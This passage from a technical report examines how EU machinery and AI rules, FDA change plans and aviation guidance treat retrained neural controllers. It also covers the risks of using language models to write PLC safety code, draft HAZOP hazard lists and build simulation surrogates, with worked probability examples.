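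The legislators reply in recital 42, which calls for protection "consistent with" the AI Act and sets the 2028 deadline to avoid a legal gap. The reply is fair on timing, because the AI Act's rules for AI in regulated products now start on the same day, although that is a year later than originally planned. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that works on occupational risks, accepts that the aim is to reorganise the duties rather than remove them. It adds that the real effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain, and nobody can judge that yet.

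### Foreseen and unforeseen changes

A machine that has been sold needs a new conformity assessment if someone makes a "substantial modification" to it. Under Article 3(16) of the Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change is substantial only if it passes all of these tests:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
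- It makes further protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the machine, or for the affected part of it. A factory that retrains a robot's network without the manufacturer's involvement could therefore legally become the manufacturer.

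The last test could miss some dangerous retraining. Suppose a factory retrains the network on images from a dark warehouse, and the network becomes worse at detecting people in daylight. The change is digital, unplanned and harmful. But if restoring the old network solves the problem, the factory does not need a new guard, and the retraining may not count as substantial. The factory would still have its ordinary duties to protect its workers.

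Foreseen updates fall outside the definition because the manufacturer should already have dealt with them. Under Recital 32, the original risk assessment should cover software updates foreseen at the time of sale and risks from any intended evolution in the machine's behaviour. This is reasonable if the manufacturer has described the updates precisely. An assessor can check a plan that specifies the data, the tests and the limits on the result, but not a statement as broad as "We may retrain the network", which covers almost any change. The text does not specify how much detail is enough.

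A planned update may need approval even if it is not a substantial modification. If the network has a type-examination certificate, the manufacturer must report any modification to the approved type that may affect conformity. It is unclear whether a retrained version that follows the original plan counts as such a modification or is already part of the approved type.

The AI Act is more explicit. Under its Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment. Article 43 is also missing from the list that the delegated acts must reflect, though the Commission could include a similar rule when it writes them.

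### Change plans for medical devices

Since December 2022, American law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve future changes to a medical device. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

Under the guidance, a manufacturer's plan should describe each planned modification, give a protocol for developing, testing and installing it, and assess its benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Updates can be automatic or manual, but the manufacturer has to specify them in advance. A significant change that the plan does not cover needs a new application.

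This is stricter than merely foreseeing an update, because the regulator reviews the test that each new version must pass. But a test that is good enough for one version may be too weak for a long series. Suppose a version that is only just unacceptable has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If ten such versions go through the test, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

To bring that back to 5%, each version would need a failure-free test about 1.8 times as long. The test cases should also be new each time, or developers may gradually fit the network to the old ones. A change plan should therefore set both a pass mark and a limit on the number of attempts.

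### Aviation's restriction to offline learning

Aviation authorities have been more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to offline learning, in which training ends before approval and the model then stays fixed. A developer can retrain the model later, but the new version counts as a change to an approved design. The guidance provides no way to approve a network that learns in flight. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap likewise treats AI that has finished learning separately from AI that continues to learn in service.

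EASA proposed its first formal specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. The 2026 Omnibus requires future aviation rules to take the AI Act's requirements into account, but its aviation amendments do not mention offline or online learning. The aviation authorities therefore chose the restriction to offline learning themselves and could relax it without a change to that law.

NASA flew its adaptive flight controllers as research systems on test aircraft. They do not contradict this policy, because the authorities are deciding what airlines may use with passengers on board.

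### Retraining the reactor's controller

Because the reactor's neural controller does not perform a safety function, points 5 and 6 of the Machinery Regulation would not require a notified body to examine it, even if it learned continuously. The general rule that control systems must not create hazardous situations would still apply.

The AI Act defines a safety component more widely, to include any component whose failure endangers people. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The software is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire. The draft also counts drift as a possible malfunction. By this reasoning, the reactor's controller could be a safety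 component too, although it would be high-risk under the Act only if the product it belongs to also needed a third-party assessment.

If all three schemes applied to the controller and it had needed approval from an outside body at the start, the schemes would treat later changes differently.

| Change to the controller | Machinery Regulation | Change plan on the FDA's model | Aviation's offline rule |
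|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer retrains it for scale in the jacket, as planned | Not substantial, but the certificate may need an addition | Allowed once the new version passes the agreed tests | Allowed as a new version, after approval of the change |
| The plant's owner retrains it for a catalyst that nobody foresaw | Substantial if it raises the risk and makes further protection necessary | Outside the plan, so a new application is likely | Needs approval as a new version |
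| The network changes its own weights every second | Allowed only if no change could lead to a hazardous situation | Possible in principle, if the plan sets limits and tests for automatic updates | No route to approval |

Scaling is the easiest case. In the earlier example, engineers had five months to retrain the controller before the loss of heat transfer reached the safe limit of 10%. The aviation rule would work if retraining, testing and approval took four months. If they took seven, the plant would have to clean the jacket early or run on its fallback controller for two months. A pre-approved plan would remove most of the wait, and its terms are easy to write because engineers can measure heat transfer. The plan might cover losses of up to 10%, require each version to handle a set of simulated near-runaways, and require the plant to keep the old version ready to restore.

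The new catalyst shows why a plan needs limits. It could change how fast the reaction heats up, the safe temperature limit and the time available for cooling. Tests designed for a scaled jacket would not reveal this, so the network might pass all of them and still respond too slowly. Somebody therefore has to review the hazard analysis before anyone retrains the network. The Machinery Regulation is the weakest of the three schemes here because it leaves the owner to decide whether the change is substantial, and the owner can do that properly only after assessing the new risk.

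Continuous learning would produce a new version of the network every second. The network is small enough that a computer could probably run several hundred simulated emergencies on each version before that version took control. But with so many versions, some bad ones would pass by luck, even if the chance of this were very small for each. A regulator would do better to approve fixed limits on the valve commands, enforced by separate software, and require proof that these limits keep the reactor safe whatever the network learns. The approval would then depend on the limits and the model of the plant, and engineers would have to repeat the proof whenever a new catalyst or scale in the reactor's jacket made that model wrong.

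## Neural networks in the design of safety systems

Engineers can use a neural network to write the program for the reactor's trip, list the hazards or predict how hot a new vessel would get, and then install a conventional system that contains no network. Because the network is used only during design, none of these approval schemes has to account for changes to it.

Using a neural network to design a safety system, but not to control the plant, weakens all three objections. Reviewers read the finished program or hazard list instead of the network's weights. They can test a design against equations for the reactor, so the network needs no causal model of its own. Drift in the plant cannot disrupt a network that does not control it, though what the network learned may already be out of date when somebody uses it. However, the checks have to find every dangerous error before start-up, because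 any they miss becomes a systematic fault in every copy of the design.

### Writing controller code

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged computer that runs a machine or part of a plant. It works in short cycles called scans. In each scan, it reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text and code, can write PLC programs from a description in plain English. Their first drafts often contain mistakes, so researchers put the model in a loop:

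1. The language model plans the program and writes it.
2. A compiler translates the program into a form the controller can run and reports errors such as an undeclared variable.
3. Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones.
4. A model checker searches the states the program can reach for one that breaks a stated rule.
5. The language model receives the error reports and revises the program, and the checks start again.

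Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM4PLC*, built an early version with Siemens, using a grammar checker, a compiler and a model checker. They report that it raised the success rate from 47% to 72%, but a program counted as a success if it compiled, even if it did not work. The 40 test files also came from a public library that the models may have seen in training. Team members took 12 hours on average to program one module of a miniature factory by hand, while an unmodified language model took two minutes.

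Later systems added stricter checks. *Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) assigns planning, coding, debugging and validation to separate agents and checks the programs against formal specifications. *AutoPLC* (2024) retrieves example code for a particular manufacturer's controllers and repairs its programs with that manufacturer's compiler. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also runs the program on a live controller, and any edit invalidates all earlier test results.

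SemaPLC succeeded on 73% of 117 tasks, averaged over seven language models, but a program needed to satisfy only 80% of the required properties to count as a success. That threshold is too lenient for a safety function, because a trip program with five required properties could pass while violating the one that requires it to shut the feed. PLC engineers who audited the tasks also found defects in the answer key for 43 of them.

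*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared direct prompting with adapted versions of LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC and AutoPLC, using the same 301 tasks and eight language models and leaving out the formal verification steps. About 84% of the programs compiled, but only 72% gave the right outputs after every scan.

| Method | Programs that compiled | Programs with the right outputs after every scan |
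|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 85% | 75% |
| LLM4PLC, adapted | 91% | 74% |
| Agents4PLC, adapted | 88% | 76% |
| AutoPLC, adapted | 72% | 63% |

The adapted AutoPLC used a different compiler and a substitute for its private library of examples, which may partly explain its low scores. Chen and colleagues' own method, CycleGen, writes five programs for each task and picks the one that does best on tests written by the same language model. CycleGen's programs gave the right outputs on 83% of tasks. With direct prompting, success fell from 87% on the shortest programs to 49% on the longest. This is mildly encouraging for trips, whose programs are usually short.

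Of 157 programs that compiled and ran but gave wrong outputs, 98 were wrong only before the last scan, so a test that looked only at that scan would have passed them. A trip program with such a fault might briefly reopen the feed valve and then shut it again.

Outputs that look correct may still fail to do the job, because equipment takes time to respond. A program might tell a gripper to close, wait one second and raise the lift. If the gripper needs longer, the lift rises without the workpiece. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore connected generated programs to simulated machines. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of easy cases but only 24.5% of hard ones, in which independent jobs shared equipment. Adding the verification loops of earlier systems did not consistently improve results. The simulated machines have not been compared with real ones, and newer models may do better.

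Companies are already using these tools. Tu and colleagues, some of whom work for the robot maker KUKA, say that internal projects there cut PLC development time by a reported average of 45%. They give no figure for faults that reached a finished machine, though a safety engineer would need that figure more.

### What a model checker catches

Suppose a language model writes this interlock for the reactor:

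```
IF Temperature > 130 THEN FeedOpen := FALSE; END_IF;
IF Reset THEN FeedOpen := TRUE; END_IF;
```

The program compiles. In simulation, the feed shuts when a tester heats the reactor to 135 °C and opens when the tester presses reset at 100 °C. But if an operator presses reset at 135 °C, the program's first line shuts the feed and its second line opens it again in the same scan.

A model checker can find this fault from one rule: at the end of every scan, if the temperature is above 130 °C, the feed is shut. The result depends only on whether the temperature is above the limit, whether someone is pressing reset and whether the feed was open before. These conditions make eight combinations, and the checker reports one that breaks the rule. The language model can then change the second line to begin "IF Reset AND Temperature <= 130". The rule now holds in all eight combinations, which is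 a proof rather than a sample of tests, but proofs about neural networks are usually harder.

Suppose the thermometer's cable breaks and the controller reads −50 °C. The program treats the reactor as cold and leaves the feed open. The proof is still valid because the rule covers only the reading, but the feed will no longer shut if the reactor overheats. An engineer can prevent this by requiring the feed to shut whenever the reading is outside the thermometer's normal range, but the checker cannot supply that requirement. It would also prove that the feed shuts at 140 °C if someone had written 140 instead of 130.

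The risk is greater when one language model writes both the program and the rules. Kim and colleagues describe an Agents4PLC program that passed all of its own checks but could never finish its task. Both the program and the rules required confirmation that a receiver held the workpiece before the machine released it. In the simulated plant, the receiver could confirm this only after the release, so the program waited forever.

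Chen and colleagues had the language model write its tests in a separate conversation, before it wrote any code. This stops the model from fitting the tests to its program, but the researchers acknowledge that the same misunderstanding can still appear in both. For a safety function, the people who did the hazard analysis should write the rules, without looking at the code.

### Generating hazard lists

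Many process companies identify their safety requirements through a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through the plant drawings and applies words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to quantities such as flow and temperature. For "no flow" in the reactor's cooling jacket, the team would enter in a table the possible causes (such as a failed pump), the likely consequence (a runaway reaction) and the existing safeguards. A language model could draft this table in minutes.

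Omitting a hazard from the draft can be far worse than including a false one, which wastes a few minutes of the team's time. Nobody writes a requirement for a hazard that is not on the list, and no test or model checker will detect that the safety function is missing. Faulty specification was already the most common primary cause of the 34 control-system incidents HSE studied, before language models existed.

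Measuring omissions is difficult because experts miss hazards too. Suppose a team of experts lists 40 hazards and a language model lists 50 real ones, of which 30 appear on both lists. The model has found 75% of the experts' hazards, and the two lists together contain 60. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from two overlapping samples like these:

total ≈ 40 × 50 / 30 ≈ 67

By this estimate, about seven hazards are on neither list. However, the formula assumes that the two lists are independent, and the model learned from documents that experts wrote. If both lists tend to omit the same hazards, the true number is higher.

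The 75% figure also gives every hazard equal weight. The ten hazards the model missed might all be minor leaks, or they might include loss of cooling. A fair comparison would rank the omissions by severity. It would also use plants whose accidents do not appear in the training data, since the model may otherwise reproduce a published accident report.

A language model is likely to miss hazards that appear in no document, such as a temporary hose or an alarm that operators routinely silence. The team should therefore make its own list of hazards before reading the model's. Otherwise, the team may check the model's entries carefully but overlook the hazards it missed.

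### Replacing a slow simulation

The trip limit of 130 °C may come from a detailed simulation, which divides the vessel into many small cells and solves equations for flow, heat and reaction in each. If one run takes six hours, testing 1,000 designs takes 250 days on one computer. Engineers can instead simulate 100 designs, which takes 25 days, and train a neural network on the results. The network, called a neural surrogate, then predicts the peak temperature of any further design in a fraction of a second.

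A surrogate can be accurate within its training range and badly wrong outside it. Suppose the heat from the reaction doubles with every 10 °C rise, and the training data cover 90 to 110 °C. A network whose units replace negative values with zero is piecewise linear, so its output eventually follows a straight line beyond the training data. The table assumes that the last linear piece passes through the true values at 105 and 110 °C.

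| Temperature | True heat | Surrogate's prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107.5 °C | 168 kW | 171 kW | +1.5% |
| 110 °C | 200 kW | 200 kW | 0% |
| 120 °C | 400 kW | 317 kW | −21% |
| 130 °C | 800 kW | 434 kW | −46% |

At the trip limit, the surrogate predicts little more than half the true heat, so engineers who relied on it might choose too small a cooling system. Tests on held-back runs from the training range would not reveal this error. Physics-informed training does not guarantee accuracy outside that range either.

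Searching for the best design makes the surrogate's errors a bigger problem, because the search tends to pick designs that those errors make look better than they are. Suppose 1,000 designs would all really peak at 120 °C, and the surrogate's errors are random with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The best-looking design will appear to peak at about 113.5 °C. Engineers can deal with this by running the solver on the few designs they might build. If the solver's results differ from the surrogate's predictions, they add the new results to the training data and search again.

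Rechecking the shortlist works less well when engineers are looking for the worst accident rather than the best design. To size a relief valve, they might use a surrogate to rank 10,000 combinations of faults and run the solver on the 20 with the highest predicted pressures. If the surrogate greatly underestimates the pressure from the worst combination, that combination will not be among the 20, and the solver runs will not reveal the error.

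Engineers could also recheck a random sample of the rejected combinations. If 299 of them all stay within the pressure limit, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rejected combinations exceed it. But nearly 100 out of 10,000 could still exceed the limit, and the 299 runs would take 75 days. A surrogate is therefore much easier to justify for improving a design than for showing that nothing worse can happen.

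### Qualifying the generator or the checker

IEC 61508 divides software tools used during development into three classes, according to how an error in the tool could affect the safety system's program.

| Class | Possible effect of an error in the tool | Example | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | None on the program, directly or indirectly | Text editor | A sensible choice of tool |
| T2 | It may fail to reveal a fault, but cannot create one | Model checker | Clear documentation, and an assessment of how the tool could fail and how much depends on it |
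| T3 | It may put a fault into the program or its data | Compiler | The T2 demands, plus evidence that the tool does what its documentation describes |

CENELEC's draft amendment for railway software notes that AI tools can belong to any of these classes. A language model that writes the reactor's trip program would be T3, and one that writes only the tests would be T2. The classes fit hazard analysis less well. IEC 61508's examples of T1 tools include requirements tools that generate no code, so an assistant that lists hazards could fall into this least demanding class, even though its omissions may be the hardest errors to catch.

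Those who want the generating tool itself qualified can cite the T3 requirements, but it is hard to see how a general language model could meet them. No document defines the correct program for every possible English description in the way that a language standard defines the correct translation of each statement for a compiler.

The opposing argument is that engineers check a human programmer's work rather than qualify the programmer as a tool, so a qualified checker should be enough for a language model's work too. IEC 61508 partly allows this. If there is no evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its documentation, developers can instead use effective measures to control the faults it may cause.

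How well this works depends on both the generator and the checker. If p is the share of generated programs that are correct, and the checks miss a share m of the faulty ones but never reject a correct one, then the faulty share of accepted programs is

(1 − p)m / (p + (1 − p)m)

The table treats GPT-5.5's success rates on easy and hard cases in PLCWorld as if they were shares of correct programs.

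| Correct programs before checking | Faulty share accepted, if checks miss 5% | Faulty share accepted, if checks miss 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 24.5% | 13% | 1.5% |

The generator's quality therefore still matters even with a good checker. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt SemaPLC with GPT-4o, the system's own checks accepted 75 programs, but six of these failed the independent evaluation.

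Checkers can also be faulty. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *K-ESBMC*, examined a model checker for ladder diagrams, a graphical PLC language that resembles relay wiring. The tool translates each diagram into another form before checking it, and nobody had proved that the translation was faithful. In one case, it left out a timer and certified a stairwell light controller as safe, even though the controller broke the stated rule by keeping the light on after the corridor was empty. In another format, it allowed the timer to behave in impossible ways and raised false alarms. The checker agreed with a second tool on most programs, and Dantas and colleagues confirmed the disagreements by running the programs on a widely used open-source controller system.

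The fault was in the handling of time, which trips often depend on. A reactor trip might wait two seconds before acting so that electrical noise doesn't set it off. A checker that ignored the timer could miss a mistake that made the delay twenty minutes instead of two seconds.

Qualifying the checker is still more practical than qualifying the language model. The checker has a defined task, changes less often and can check programs from any source, including people. For a short trip program, a qualified checker, independently written rules and a reviewer who reads every line should give better evidence than any test of the language model. For a large program with many interacting jobs, reviewers may be unable to read every line closely, and a generator that is usually wrong would be a poor starting point however good the checker was.

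The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 does not settle the dispute. To use a language model at Level B1, a developer would have to show that it belongs in Class II, perhaps by arguing that the compiler, tests and model checker are the additional methods this class requires. The report does not say whether checks on the output can count as additional methods when nobody can check the model itself. Its table also requires models at this level to stay frozen, so a tool that kept learning from each project would not qualify.

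TR 5469 covers AI that helps to develop protective functions but gives no method for AI that helps to make a plant inherently safer. It would offer little guidance, for example, to engineers who used a surrogate model to choose a smaller vessel in which the reaction could not run away.

### Reasons, versions and old drawings

Opacity also creates a record-keeping problem. In ten years, an engineer may want to shorten the trip's two-second delay and will need to know why it is there. It might filter out noise from a nearby motor, or the language model might have copied it from an unrelated example. The model could give only a post-hoc explanation, which could be false. A named engineer should therefore record the reason for each safety-related choice when approving it, with a link to the hazard analysis. The IET recommends including AI tools in configuration management so that engineers can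 trace their output back to the safety specification.

The tool may also change between projects. Chen and colleagues used most of their language models through online services, and note that the model names did not identify fixed versions. An engineer who repeated a request a year later might therefore get a different program. CENELEC's draft advises developers to record the versions of changing models and data, and to consider keeping local copies in case a supplier withdraws the tool. An update to the language model does not affect a trip that is already installed. But when engineers next modify the trip, a new version of the model might rewrite the whole program to change one line, and they would have to repeat all the checks.

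Outdated plant documents can do more damage than an outdated language model. Suppose the reactor's drawings still show an emergency relief system that technicians removed years ago. A language model that reads them may count the system as a layer of protection that fails once in 100 demands. The reactor's safety calculation would then allow the trip to fail on one demand in two instead of one in 200, and the trip would no longer need a SIL. The arithmetic would be correct, and a newer model with the same drawings would probably make the same mistake. Somebody has to check the drawings against the plant itself before the analysis begins.
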